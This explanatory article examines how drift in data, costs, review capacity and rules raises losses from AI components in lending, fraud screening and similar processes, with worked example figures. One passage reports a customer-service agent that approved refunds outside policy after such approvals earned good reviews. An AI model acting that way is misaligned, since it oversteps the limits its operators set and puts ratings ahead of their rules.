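# Drift in data and boundary conditions as a source of AI risk in business processes

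## What an AI component in a business process takes as given

Many businesses now leave one step of a process, the AI component, to a learned model, which may score a loan application, flag a payment, order stock or answer a customer. Its builders test it on data from a particular period, with a particular arrangement of people and software around it, and both can change once the component is in use. Drift is the general name for such change. It can raise the losses that a component causes even when the model was good to begin with and nobody has altered it.

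In March 2026 the broadcaster CNBC reported on AI systems that fail unnoticed, including one at a beverage maker. According to DigitalToday, the system failed to recognise the company's products under new holiday labels and kept ordering more production, which left hundreds of thousands of surplus units. Știrile ProTV's *Riscurile tăcute ale inteligenței artificiale*, a Romanian account of the same report, adds that the system treated the unfamiliar labels as an error signal, and credits the story to John Bruggeman, chief information security officer at the IT firm CBTS. Neither account names the company or gives the cost of the surplus. The story is one expert's anecdote, reported second-hand, so it illustrates how such a loss can happen but not how often.

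Everything in the factory may have been working properly. Suppose the system had read ordinary labels correctly for months, and the production line filled the orders it received. Then marketing approved a seasonal design. A component's reference conditions are the data and circumstances under which an organisation tests and approves it. Here they presumably covered only the everyday labels, and they also seem to have included a direct path from the system's output to production. If a planner had signed off each order, the same misreading might have led only to a few phone calls. A component's boundary conditions are the surrounding circumstances that its design takes as given, such as this direct path.

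### The circumstances around the component

Case volume is the most obvious condition that an AI component takes as given. An insurer's component for sorting claims might misroute 2 percent of them. At 500 claims a day, staff have ten to correct by evening. If a hailstorm brings in 5,000 claims a day, the same error rate leaves them a hundred.

The cost of an error can change even when the volume does not. A bank that can recall a transfer within a day loses little when its fraud filter misses a fraudulent one. After the bank switches to instant payments, it can no longer get the money back. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) assigns the same cost to every wrong prediction when comparing policies for updating deployed models, but notes that fraud decisions call for different costs for false alarms and missed cases.

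Many AI components are designed to send doubtful cases to a person, so they depend on having enough reviewers. In a consent order against the credit bureau Equifax, the CFPB (2025), the US regulator of consumer finance, found that the company had missed a five-business-day deadline for passing on consumers' disputes many times, partly because it had too few staff. The finding concerns dispute handling rather than a learned model, but a component that relies on reviewers to catch its mistakes is vulnerable to the same kind of shortage.

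The software connected to an AI component determines how far the component's errors spread. An absurd demand forecast does little harm when a buyer reads it on a screen and ignores it, but if the IT department has connected the forecast to the purchasing system, the system places an order based on it.

Users change too, or respond in ways nobody planned for. CNBC's second example, from IBM, is a customer service agent that began approving refunds outside policy. According to Știrile ProTV, this started after such approvals had earned good reviews. DigitalToday reports that IBM's Suja Viswesan attributed the problem to unexpected situations meeting automated decisions, not to a technical defect. But an agent that can put ratings ahead of policy looks badly designed from the start, and the reviews may only have exposed the flaw.

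An AI component also takes existing rules as given. For a year, the US government kept missed student-loan payments off borrowers' credit records. This grace period expired in September 2024, Fortune (2025) reported. Liberty Street Economics, a blog of the New York Fed, estimated that more than nine million borrowers would face significant drops in their credit scores in the first half of 2025. From January through March, according to CBS News' *Student borrowers' credit scores are taking a hit. Here's why that matters*, scores fell by more than 100 points for 2.2 million delinquent borrowers, and by at least 150 for another million. Many of these people had presumably missed payments during the grace period too, but their scores did not reflect it. A lender that used the score as an input therefore received different data because a rule had changed.

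### How the data can change

Three distributions can describe most changes in data. For example, a lender might use an AI component to estimate the chance of default from each application. The inputs, X, include credit score, income and existing debts, and the outcome, Y, is default or repayment. P(X) describes how often each kind of application arrives, P(Y|X) is the probability of default for an application with given contents, and P(Y) is the overall default rate.

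| Type | What changes | What stays fixed in the pure case | At the lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input drift | P(X) | P(Y\|X) | More applicants have high credit scores |
| Concept drift | P(Y\|X) | P(X) | Applicants with the same score default more often than before |
| Base-rate shift | P(Y) | P(X\|Y) | Defaults become more common, though defaulters as a group look the same on paper |
| Data fault | The recorded X | The true inputs and their relation to Y | A bug upstream lowers the recorded scores of unchanged applicants |

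Terms for drift vary between papers. Input drift is also called data drift or covariate shift, and base-rate shift is also called label shift. Sadeghian and colleagues use "drift" only for concept drift, so a finding of no drift in one paper may be compatible with considerable drift as another paper defines it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) illustrates covariate shift with a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. The beverage case comes closest to input drift, because a familiar bottle in holiday packaging presents much the same problem.

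Real cases usually involve more than one kind of drift. During the pandemic, income support and forbearance (permission to postpone payments) changed the distribution of American credit scores, which for a lender is input drift. The Federal Reserve (2024) found that the share of subprime borrowers, those with scores below 620, fell faster than before. There was also concept drift, because the same score now went with more missed payments. Fox Business' *Loan delinquencies could be early sign of economic trouble*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that borrowers were falling behind on credit cards and personal loans opened in mid-2021 at rates typical of scores 25 points lower. For car loans the gap was 10 points.

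The CFPB calculated that about 8 percent of the cards issued in 2016 had become delinquent after roughly four years. The 2021 cards reached that level just after two years, and the 2022 cards sooner still. The CFPB attributed this to lenders taking on more risk, which would make it input drift (a change in who borrows) rather than concept drift (a change in what the same application implies). The two are hard to separate because the distinction depends partly on what the lender records. If the credit score is the only input, an influx of people whose scores had risen through postponed payments counts as concept drift. If the lender also records postponed payments, much of the same change becomes a shift in P(X), the distribution of inputs. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) allows for this by assigning each x a distribution of outcomes instead of a single correct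 answer, so that unmeasured causes can also affect the outcome.

Base-rate shift overlaps with the other types by plain arithmetic. If defaulters and repayers each look as they did before, Bayes' rule gives

new odds of default = old odds × (new overall odds ÷ old overall odds)

for every applicant alike. Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, trained three kinds of model on loans that the online lender LendingClub made in 2013 and tested them on its loans from 2016. The recorded default rate was 15.6 percent in the earlier year and 23.3 percent in the later one. On the assumption of a pure base-rate shift, the odds rise by a factor of about 1.64, so an applicant whom the old model rates at 10 percent really stands at about 15.4 percent. P(Y|X) has therefore changed for everybody, and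 P(X) has changed too, since more applications now resemble those of defaulters. The order of the applicants is the same as before, because multiplying all the odds by one factor leaves a ranking alone.

The LendingClub results fit this pattern fairly well. The models ranked borrowers no worse in 2016 than in 2013: the chance that a model rated a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer lay between 0.61 and 0.66 in both years. The predicted probabilities, however, missed the observed default rates by 7 to 8 percentage points on average. Adding a single constant to all the log-odds removed 64 to 93 percent of that error. (The constant came from the 2016 outcomes themselves, so it served as a diagnosis and not as a repair that a lender could have made at the time.)

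Shoeibi and colleagues still could not determine what had caused the rise. Their data set contains only loans with a settled outcome. A loan that defaults may settle early while a good one runs for years, so the settled loans of a recent year may include too many defaults. They could not check this because the data lacked the loan terms and the snapshot date. They also could not rule out a modest concept drift, because when they introduced artificial changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes, their tests responded clearly only to the largest changes, and only for one of the three kinds of model.

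A data fault can look like a real change in the people a model scores. On 17 March 2022, a code change at Equifax caused certain scoring models to calculate date-based inputs, such as whether a consumer had ever been 60 days late on a credit card, from a fixed date instead of the current one. The error lasted until 8 April. According to Equifax's own analysis, as the CFPB recounts it, more than 600,000 people received scores at least 10 points too low, and lenders may have offered thousands of them worse terms. The error lowered these scores even though the borrowers had not become riskier. The $15 million penalty in the CFPB's *Equifax, Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC* also covers mishandled disputes, so it does not measure the cost of the error alone.

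The distinction between corrupted data and real drift matters because their remedies conflict. Sadeghian and colleagues note that both can produce the same signal in a detector that tracks error rates, and that adapting a model to corrupted data is an error. A lender that retrained its component on those three weeks of scores could have taught it to rate low scores as safer than they are, and that error would have remained after the bug was fixed.

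Drift also differs in its timing. The Equifax fault was abrupt, starting and ending on specific dates. The decline in the quality of new credit cards was gradual, continuing from one year's cards to the next. Holiday labels are recurrent, disappearing in January and returning the next winter, perhaps in a new design. The same cause can also have different timing in the world and in the data. The student-loan grace period ended in September, but the large falls in credit scores came only in the following quarters. A lender that tracked the rule therefore had some months to prepare, while one that tracked only the scores had no such notice.

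### Risk and sound engineering

The risk of a component is the expected loss from its errors over a stated period, such as a year. The expected loss is the average loss over all the cases that might arrive, weighted by their probability. An error that occurs in one case in 10,000 and costs $50,000 adds $5 to the expected loss per case, while an error that occurs in one case in 100 and costs $20 adds 20 cents.

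This makes risk a property of the component together with its circumstances. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* defines the error of a model h twice, once for the source distribution S, on which its builders trained it, and once for the target distribution T, on which somebody uses it:

ε_S(h) = average of ℓ(Y, h(X)) over S

ε_T(h) = average of ℓ(Y, h(X)) over T

Here ℓ is the loss when the model's output is h(X) and the true outcome is Y. Both lines use the same model and loss function, but the errors can differ because the cases differ. In a business process, ℓ can also change when the cost of an error changes, and the number of cases can change too. The risk may then rise even if the data stay the same.

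After a loss, the people responsible for a component often say that they engineered it soundly. They may be right that it met its requirements under the reference conditions, but this does not show how it behaves under others. Wang (2026) makes this point about credit scoring in *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration*. A well-specified model can perform worse later, even though the relation between inputs and outcome has not changed, because the applicants have moved into a region of the data with few training examples. A new sales channel can also lower a scorecard's measured power to separate good borrowers from bad, even when the scorecard ranks applicants within each channel as well as before. According to Wang, SR 11-7, the model risk guidance issued by US bank supervisors in 2011, asked banks both to evaluate a model's conceptual soundness at development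 and to keep checking its performance as products, exposures and markets changed.

Blaming drift for an AI component's errors requires evidence that the component once worked under its reference conditions. Starbucks put an AI tool for counting syrup and milk into its North American stores and retired it after nine months. Maruccia's *Starbucks tried using AI to count syrup bottles*, citing Reuters, reports that the tool could miss a bottle of peppermint syrup while counting the bottles next to it. The article doesn't link the errors to a change in the products or the stores. The tool may have been too inaccurate from the start, despite years of earlier testing.

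The beverage maker's system is harder to classify. Holiday packaging returns every year, so a critic could fairly call its absence from the tests an engineering failure. Whether the system was sound depends on the company's written requirements, and if these did not list the label designs it had to handle, the question has no clear answer.

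## How a change in data or conditions changes the expected loss

To turn the average loss per case into a monthly sum of money, a business counts the errors its AI component makes and puts a price on each kind. Take a bank whose component screens payments for fraud. It flags suspicious payments, and staff review each flagged payment before they release or refuse it. The component can miss a fraud, or it can raise a false alarm by flagging a legitimate payment. The basic formula is

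monthly loss = missed frauds × cost per missed fraud + false alarms × cost per false alarm

Staff can review only so many alerts a month. Beyond that number, some frauds go through even though the component flagged them, and the bank loses the money just the same. To include this limit, let N be the number of payments, p the share that are fraudulent, d the share of fraud that the component flags, f the share of legitimate payments that it flags, and K the number of reviews staff can do. Then

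alerts = N × [p × d + (1 − p) × f]

r = K ÷ alerts, or 1 if staff can review everything

missed frauds = N × p × (1 − r × d)

false alarms reviewed = N × (1 − p) × f × r

The formula assumes that reviewers always judge correctly, that the alerts they don't get to are a random share of the total, and that the bank releases the payments behind those alerts. The product r × d is the share of fraud that the bank stops. Fraiman and Fraiman (2026), in *Imbalanced Classification under Capacity Constraints*, define the same quantity under the name "capacity-adjusted detection rate" and also assume random selection.

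Risk sensitivity is the change in the expected loss divided by the change in one condition, with everything else held fixed. It is measured in units such as dollars a month per percentage point of fraud.

### A fraud-screening example

The numbers here are invented. The bank handles 1,000,000 payments a month, of which 0.5 percent are fraudulent. Its component flags 80 percent of the fraud and 1 percent of the legitimate payments. A missed fraud costs $400, a false alarm costs $10, and staff can do 15,000 reviews. The component therefore misses 1,000 of the 5,000 frauds, which costs $400,000, and raises 9,950 false alarms, which cost another $99,500.

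| Situation | Alerts | Missed frauds | Monthly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 13,950 | 1,000 | $499,500 |
| A: fraud doubles to 1% of payments | 17,900 | 3,296 | about $1.40 million |
| B: the component flags only 60% of fraud | 12,950 | 2,000 | $899,500 |
| C: a missed fraud costs $900 | 13,950 | 1,000 | $999,500 |
| A, B and C together | 15,900 | 4,340 | about $4.0 million |

In Scenario A, a base-rate shift, the component is as good at recognising fraud as before. With enough reviewers, the bank would miss 2,000 frauds and lose $899,000. But there are 2,900 more alerts than reviews, and if the unreviewed alerts are a random share of all alerts, about 1,296 of them are frauds. Releasing these frauds brings the loss to about $1.40 million, so more than half of the increase comes from unreviewed alerts.

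The loss depends heavily on which alerts staff leave unreviewed. If all 2,900 were false alarms, the loss would be $870,000, and if all were frauds, it would be about $2.06 million. A bank that reviews the most suspicious payments first should have a loss closer to the lower figure, if the component's scores still rank payments well.

Rules can require a bank to release a payment that nobody has had time to review. On Pix, the instant payment system of Brazil's central bank, a bank may hold a suspicious transfer for at most 30 minutes by day and 60 at night. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulates this system, and in the simulation an unreviewed transfer settles when the time runs out. A bank free to keep holding unreviewed payments would avoid the missed frauds, but in Scenario A it would also hold about 1,600 legitimate payments.

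Scenario B might arise from concept drift, for example if criminals learn to make their payments look ordinary. The loss rises by $400,000, but the number of alerts falls by 1,000 and the number of frauds that staff confirm falls from 4,000 to 3,000, so a manager could easily mistake the change for a drop in crime. One clue is that the share of alerts that turn out to be fraud drops from 29 to 23 percent, but the bank only sees this if it records what its reviewers find.

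In Scenario C, neither the payments nor the component changes. Suppose the average fraud takes $1,000 and the bank used to recover 60 percent of it by recalling the payment, leaving a loss of $400. If the bank then moves to payments that it cannot recall and recovers only 10 percent, a missed fraud costs $900. Such a low recovery rate is realistic. Zeimarani and colleagues report from central bank data that Pix's recovery mechanism returned 9 percent of the money in accepted fraud claims in 2025. The increase in loss would not change any statistic computed from the bank's inputs, scores or alerts.

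The higher cost also makes the component's threshold for flagging payments out of date. If scores match the actual chance of fraud and reviewers have time to spare, then at $400 per missed fraud, flagging a payment pays off when its chance of fraud exceeds 10 ÷ (10 + 400), or about 2.4 percent. At $900, the break-even point drops to about 1.1 percent. A threshold set for the old cost therefore lets through some payments that are now worth checking.

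Accuracy, the share of payments that the component classifies correctly, would not reveal these changes. It is 98.9 percent at the baseline and in Scenario C, and 98.8 percent in Scenarios A and B. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) criticises accuracy in medical testing on similar grounds, because it weights both kinds of error equally and assumes that cases in use resemble those in the test. The usual alternative, the area under the ROC curve (AUC), measures how well a model ranks cases, and it would not reveal a doubling of fraud or of its cost either. The paper proposes averaging cost-weighted performance over a plausible range of base rates. For the bank, this would mean calculating the loss at several fraud rates between, say, 0.3 and 1 percent before deciding whether the component is good enough.

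### Why one-at-a-time estimates fail

If all three scenarios happen in the same month, the formula gives an expected loss of about $4.0 million. A risk analyst who varied each condition separately and added the increases to the baseline would get only about $2.3 million, since Scenario A adds about $902,000, Scenario B $400,000 and Scenario C $500,000.

Most of the cost comes from missed frauds, and equals the number of frauds times the share missed times the cost of each missed fraud. The number of frauds doubles, the share missed doubles from 20 to 40 percent, and the cost of each missed fraud grows by a factor of 2.25, to $900. Together, these changes multiply the original $400,000 by nine, to $3.6 million, even with unlimited reviewers. Adding up the effects of the separate changes understates the increase, because the component also misses the extra frauds more often, and each one it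 misses costs more.

Interactions can also offset each other. If fraud doubles and detection falls to 60 percent, but the cost stays at $400, the loss is about $1.83 million, only slightly more than the $1.80 million predicted by adding the effects of each change. The weaker component misses a larger share of the extra fraud, but it also raises fewer alerts, so the overflow shrinks from 2,900 alerts to 900. If fraud doubles and the higher cost applies, the loss is $3.05 million, far more than the predicted $1.90 million.

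Thresholds cause a separate problem, because a sensitivity measured on one side of a threshold doesn't hold on the other. At the baseline, each extra 0.1 percentage point of fraud costs the bank $79,900 a month. Five such increases would bring the monthly loss to $899,000, the figure for Scenario A without a capacity limit. But the reviewers run out of time once fraud reaches about 0.63 percent of payments. Just past that point, another 0.1 percentage point costs about $181,000 a month, because every additional alert pushes another out of the queue. The reviewers also run out of time if payment volume grows by only 7.5 percent.

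Simulations by Zeimarani and colleagues suggest that real queues may leave more alerts unreviewed than the formula predicts. The team tuned a fraud-screening rule so that its alerts would keep five analysts fully busy, then varied the number of analysts. With six analysts, 2 percent of alerts expired and 13 percent of the victims' money was lost. These shares rose to 19 and 18 percent with five analysts, 59 and 29 percent with four, and 77 and 34 percent with three. Based on a simple ratio of capacity to workload, four analysts would leave only about 20 percent of alerts unreviewed. The gap probably arises because overloaded analysts keep starting on alerts that are about to expire and finish some of them too late.

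The time of day when analysts worked mattered almost as much as how many there were. When the simulated bank spread its analyst hours evenly over the day, 52 percent of alerts expired, compared with 2 percent when it scheduled the same number of hours to follow the arrival of payments. A monthly capacity of 15,000 reviews can therefore be too small for 13,950 alerts if too many of them arrive on Friday evenings. The exact percentages depend on review times and reviewer accuracy, which Zeimarani and colleagues had to assume because no public data exist.

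They also raised the amount of fraud while keeping the team and the screening rules fixed. At twice the usual rate, the rule that blocked the most suspicious payments outright still lost 12 percent of victims' money, so the total loss roughly doubled. At five times the usual rate, every rule they tested lost between 37 and 59 percent, and the blocking rule's total loss was at least fifteen times as large as at the usual rate. Assuming from the first result that loss grows in proportion to fraud would have predicted only a fivefold increase.

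Alerts also exceed review capacity outside simulations. New York's financial regulator found that Block, the company behind the payment service Cash App, had let its backlog of suspicious-activity alerts grow from 18,000 in 2018 to more than 169,000 by 2020. According to BankersOnline, the regulator blamed this partly on Block's failure to predict how a growing customer base would affect the number of alerts. Block settled for $40 million (Axios, *Block settles with New York for $40 million over compliance failures*, 2025). The case concerned controls against money laundering, and neither account mentions whether a learned model raised the alerts, but a backlog grows whenever alerts arrive faster than they can be reviewed, whether or not a model raises them.

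People also respond to changed conditions, and a calculation that holds everything else fixed leaves out that response. Since October 2024, UK payment firms have had to reimburse eligible victims of authorised push payment (APP) scams, in which a criminal tricks a customer into sending money. The firm that receives such a payment is now liable for half of the reimbursable loss. This resembles Scenario C, since a missed scam became more expensive for the receiving firm even if the payment looked the same as before. But firms tightened their controls, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), and the average monthly value of scams was about 21 percent lower in the first year than in 2023. Total reimbursement costs across the market did not rise. Firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention, claims handling and other administration,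 which the loss formula does not include. The evaluation could not isolate the rule's effect because the rule applied to every firm at once.

### Ranking the conditions

A bank cannot monitor every condition equally closely, so it helps to know which ones matter most. A common approach is to make each condition 10 percent worse and compare the results. The table below shows this comparison for the invented bank, along with the results of a larger change.

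| Condition | 10% worse | Added monthly loss | Larger change | Added monthly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of fraud flagged | 80% to 72% | $160,000 | Falls to 60% | $400,000 |
| Payment volume | 1.1 million | $87,000 | 1.5 million | $887,000 |
| Review capacity | 13,500 | $48,000 | 7,500 | $694,000 |
| Cost per missed fraud | $440 | $40,000 | $900 | $500,000 |
| Fraud rate | 0.55% | $40,000 | 1% | $902,000 |
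| Share of legitimate payments flagged | 1.1% | $10,000 | 2% | $621,000 |

The share of fraud flagged ranks first for small changes and last for larger ones. A few more false alarms cost the bank little, at $10 each, but if their number doubles, they fill the queue and the bank misses nearly 1,500 more frauds. A ranking based only on small changes would have led the bank to ignore false alarms.

The larger changes in the table are not equally likely, so a fair ranking also needs probabilities. If the bank thinks fraud has a 5 percent chance of doubling in a given month, this adds about $45,000 to the expected loss. A 20 percent chance of detection falling to 60 percent adds $80,000 and should rank higher. These probabilities will often be guesses, but writing them down is still better than assuming that every condition is equally likely to move by 10 percent, which is also a guess.

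After ranking single conditions, the bank should calculate the loss for pairs of them. Six conditions make only 15 pairs, few enough for a spreadsheet. Pairs with a common cause deserve the most attention. For instance, a move to instant payments could both raise the cost of a missed fraud and attract more fraud, a combination that came to $3.05 million above.

### What the formula leaves out

An average cost per missed fraud hides the rare large ones. *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud*, a paper from 2020, instead adds up the amount of each fraudulent transaction. If the bank misses 1,000 frauds averaging $400 and then one fraudulent business transfer of $200,000, its loss from missed frauds rises by half, although the share of frauds it catches has barely changed. Penalties are even harder to fit into an average. In 2026, the New York Attorney General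 secured $45 million from Block over fraud on Cash App, on top of the $40 million settlement, according to the office's *Attorney General James Secures $45 Million from Block for Enabling Fraud*.

The formula also leaves out some of the bank's own costs. *FraudFox* (2026), which deals with fraudulent orders, includes a cost for every investigation, even those that uncover fraud, and a separate cost for annoying an honest customer. The formula includes no cost for reviewing the 4,000 real frauds. It also assumes that reviewers make no mistakes, whereas Zeimarani and colleagues assumed that analysts would stop 85 percent of the account takeovers they reviewed but only 55 percent of the scams in which a victim authorises the payment. If the invented bank's reviewers recognised 80 percent of the fraud they reviewed, its baseline loss would be $819,500 instead of $499,500. Retraining a model also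 costs money, and Sadeghian and colleagues subtract the cost of each such response in the same calculation that accounts for errors.

Harm to third parties appears in the formula only if the bank has to pay for it, so a bank that calculates only its own loss would record an improvement if it rejected more claims. In the UK, firms reimbursed 88 percent of the money lost to APP scams between October 2024 and March 2026, or £316 million, according to the payments regulator, PSR (2026). Victims bore the remaining £43 million or so. Frontier Economics puts the reimbursed share at 65 percent in the first year, probably because it also counts scams outside the rule's scope.

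The formula also adds up losses regardless of who suffers them. Suppose a tenth of the bank's legitimate payments come from recent immigrants, and the component flags 4 percent of these but only 0.67 percent of the others. The bank still has 9,950 false alarms and a loss of $499,500, as if it flagged everyone at the same rate. A shift in the customer base could widen this disparity without changing the total. The bank would notice only if it calculated the error rates for each group separately.

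### Re-estimating risk during operation

A bank could repeat this calculation every month with new figures. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a system that would continually re-estimate the risk from a running AI system, which they define as expected harm over a stated period. CENTRY would predict the AI system's next interaction, measure how surprising the actual one was, and infer whether the data, the hardware or the model was the likely source of any added risk. It could then restrict that part.

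Banerjee and Raju use the example of an AI assistant that gives clinicians information about medicines. When asked about two drugs taken together, the assistant answers that no special review is needed. CENTRY had assigned a probability of 4 percent to such a confident, unsourced answer. It attributes the answer to the data and makes the assistant rely on approved sources, two of which must agree before the assistant may give a confident answer. Banerjee and Raju chose all the numbers for illustration and have not tested the system experimentally. Apart from this example, their evidence consists of theorems that hold under stated assumptions, some of them demanding. For instance, the limit on how long CENTRY takes to detect a lasting change holds only if its filter is given the size of that change from the moment it begins.

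CENTRY also expresses the total risk as the sum of separate parts for data, hardware and model, and assigns any interactions to one part or another. Banerjee and Raju present this as a first approximation. In the fraud example, interactions account for about $1.7 million of the $4.0 million loss, so how CENTRY assigned them could determine which part was blamed for the loss. And because CENTRY monitors only an AI system's inputs and outputs, it would not detect that a missed fraud now costs $900.

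## Why testing before launch does not predict the change

The fraud-screening bank could calculate its losses because the example supplied the new conditions, such as a doubling of fraud. A real bank would have to predict which conditions will change and how its component will perform under them, and the usual test doesn't provide that information. In that test, the builders train the model on part of the historical data and count its errors on the rest, called the held-out data. Both parts come from the same period and the same customers, so a good score shows only how the model would do on similar cases.

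A more careful team also tests on altered data, or trains on older records and tests on newer ones. These tests catch more but still miss a good deal.

### Models with the same score

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data. These models may have learned different things, and the differences matter once the data change. Which model a company ends up with can depend on the random seed, an arbitrary number that determines a model's starting values.

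Their simplest example is an epidemic. In the early weeks, the number of infections grows at the rate

β − 1/D

where β measures how fast an infected person passes the disease on and D is the number of days for which people stay infectious. Early case counts reveal this difference but not β and D separately. A β of 0.3 with a D of 10 fits the counts as well as a β of 0.7 with a D of 2, since both give 0.2. But in the standard epidemic model, the first pair leads to a peak at which 30 percent of the population is ill at once, and the second to a peak below 5 percent.

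The same thing happens with large networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image-recognition model that differed only in their random seeds. On held-out photographs, the copies averaged 75.9 percent accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, they averaged 19.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary photographs barely predicted its score on the pixelated ones.

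Another of their experiments, closer to a business process, used a model that predicts acute kidney injury from the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The team trained 15 versions, which differed in random seed and network type and scored almost the same on held-out records. Then they shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests that have no direct bearing on the diagnosis. The scores fell and varied more between versions. Two versions that differed only in their seeds each changed many decisions, mostly for different patients or at different times.

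The time of a blood test depends partly on staffing and ward rounds, which are boundary conditions. The versions relied on these conditions to different degrees, so if a hospital rescheduled its rounds, one version might work well and another badly.

None of these experiments followed a model over time. *Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) did so with several kinds of network. In one task, the networks sorted American high-school portraits by sex after training on all portraits up to a given year. The better convolutional networks, a standard design for images, got about 92.8 percent right on held-out portraits from the training period but only about 79 percent on later years. A small network with no built-in assumptions about images fell from about 69 to 62 percent, half as large a drop.

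Holzinger and Colletti conclude that accuracy on held-out data neither guarantees nor predicts robustness over time. However, by robustness they mainly mean a small loss of accuracy, and the convolutional networks were still far more accurate in later years on average, losing their lead only in the most distant years. On a second task, predicting star ratings from Amazon reviews, the models with the lowest initial error also got worse fastest, and the ranking eventually reversed.

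Scores on held-out data are a reasonable guide when a company has to choose between models for the near future. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) found that models with higher ordinary accuracy also tend to be more accurate on shifted data. But the scores are much less useful for estimating next year's losses, which depend on how far the chosen model's accuracy will fall.

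### How models age

The often-quoted claim that 91 percent of AI models get worse over time comes from *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022). The study paired each of 32 data sets with each of four types of model, making 128 pairs. The models predicted flight delays at 15 airports, the next day's price of 11 stocks, patient delays at four outpatient facilities, and temperature and humidity in Basel.

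The team simulated 20,000 deployments. In each one, they picked a random launch date, trained a model on the preceding year of data, and tested it on data from a randomly chosen number of days after launch. They then calculated

relative error = mean squared error at that age ÷ mean squared error at launch

A value of 1 means the model is as good as it was at launch. Vela and colleagues kept only pairs whose models predicted well at first, and only data sets in which the target quantity never changed abruptly. They report "temporal model degradation in 91% of cases", or about 116 of the 128 pairs.

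The article doesn't state how much the relative error had to rise, or for how long, before a pair counted. It defines a limit, a doubling of the error, only for a separate analysis of two data sets. A pair whose error rose by 5 percent may therefore count the same as one whose error tripled.

The sample is also narrow. Airports and stocks make up 26 of the 32 data sets, and the data sets within each group aren't independent, since a storm delays flights at several airports and a market fall hits most stocks. Squared error is a further problem for the stocks, because it quadruples if a share price doubles and the model is still off by the same percentage, although many users would consider the model just as good. So 91 percent describes this collection of pairs, and a company can't use it as the probability that its own component will get worse.

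Vela and colleagues also argue that ageing is a separate phenomenon from drift, because it occurred in data without abrupt changes. This seems too strong, because a fixed model has the same expected error whenever its cases come from the same distribution. If its expected error rises, something about the cases must have changed. The change may have been gradual, or it may have been in the relation between inputs and outcomes, where a chart of the outcomes wouldn't show it. Their argument does hold against the assumption that a given amount of drift causes a given amount of harm.

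The individual curves are more informative than the 91 percent. Some models of weather and patient traffic stayed accurate for several years. One neural network worked well for a year and then deteriorated sharply, while a linear regression trained on the same data didn't. In other cases the median error barely changed but the gap between good and bad results widened, so a manager who watched only the median would have noticed little.

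Newer studies have found the same variety. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) tracked a classifier that predicts engagement with questions on the Stack Exchange forums. Without retraining, its AUC declined steadily over 52 weeks, from about 0.76 to below 0.45, where 0.5 is no better than chance. *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025) found no general gradual decline in the accuracy of processor and memory use forecasts on 16 series. The error jumped between weeks 20 and 25 on one machine and in the first weeks on another, where the forecasts later recovered without any update because the data resembled the training data again.

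According to *From Network Experience to Subscriber Retention* (2026), a mobile operator's model for predicting which customers will leave met its targets for at most two test windows, each six months long and starting a month after the previous one. In the second window, a much smaller share of the customers it flagged actually left, although it still identified nearly the same share of those who did leave. Neither the measured shift in the inputs nor the share of missing values explained the drop.

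How much a model's performance declines also depends on the method used to build it. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) compared ways of building models that estimate suicide risk from hospital records. After eight years, the average loss in AUC relative to a freshly trained model ranged from about 5 percent to more than 17 percent. The method with the smallest loss had been the weakest to begin with, so a buyer who selected for stability alone would have got a model that performed poorly throughout.

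Even when a model is tested only on records newer than its training data, the result depends on how the earlier records are split. Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, tested models on TabReD, a benchmark of tables with dated records. Its standard procedure trains on older records, uses the latest ones before a cutoff to choose the best version of the model, and tests on records from after the cutoff. When Cai and Ye instead used a random sample of the records from before the cutoff to choose the version, the models did better on the later test and their ranking changed. The main reason was that more of the newest records went into training. Two competent teams could therefore test the same models on the same later records and recommend different ones.

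### Familiar inputs with new outcomes

A team that expects its applicants to be older in future can give the older people in its test data more weight. This simulates input drift but doesn't change the recorded outcomes. The team is therefore assuming that P(Y|X) will stay the same, and the test can't show what happens if the same inputs start to lead to different outcomes.

To find out how much this matters, Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023), trained models on one population and used them on another. They ran 22 methods in more than 86,000 configurations on data from the US census and traffic records. A technique called DISDE then split each loss of accuracy into two parts. It concentrates on inputs that are common in both populations, giving an input x a weight proportional to

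p(x) × q(x) ÷ [p(x) + q(x)]

where p(x) and q(x) are its frequencies in the first and second population. If the model still does worse in the second population after this weighting, the frequency of the inputs can't be the reason, so DISDE attributes that part of the loss to P(Y|X).

| Data | Trained on → used on | Accuracy lost (points) | Share due to P(Y\|X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
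| Residential mobility | Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Taxi trips | New York → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Public health coverage | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Traffic accidents | California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health coverage | 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |

Changes in P(Y|X) accounted for over half of the loss in 87.2 percent of the population pairs with a loss of more than 8 points, though the paper's introduction gives this share as 80 percent. Liu and colleagues suspect that missing variables are the cause. A census record doesn't contain the local cost of living or the state of the job market, so two people with identical records, one in San Diego and one in San Juan, can have different incomes.

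Held-out scores also became less useful for choosing a model. Differences between models in accuracy on the original data accounted for 75 percent of the variation in their accuracy on the new data when the data changed from 2010 to 2017, but only 19 percent when it changed from California to Puerto Rico.

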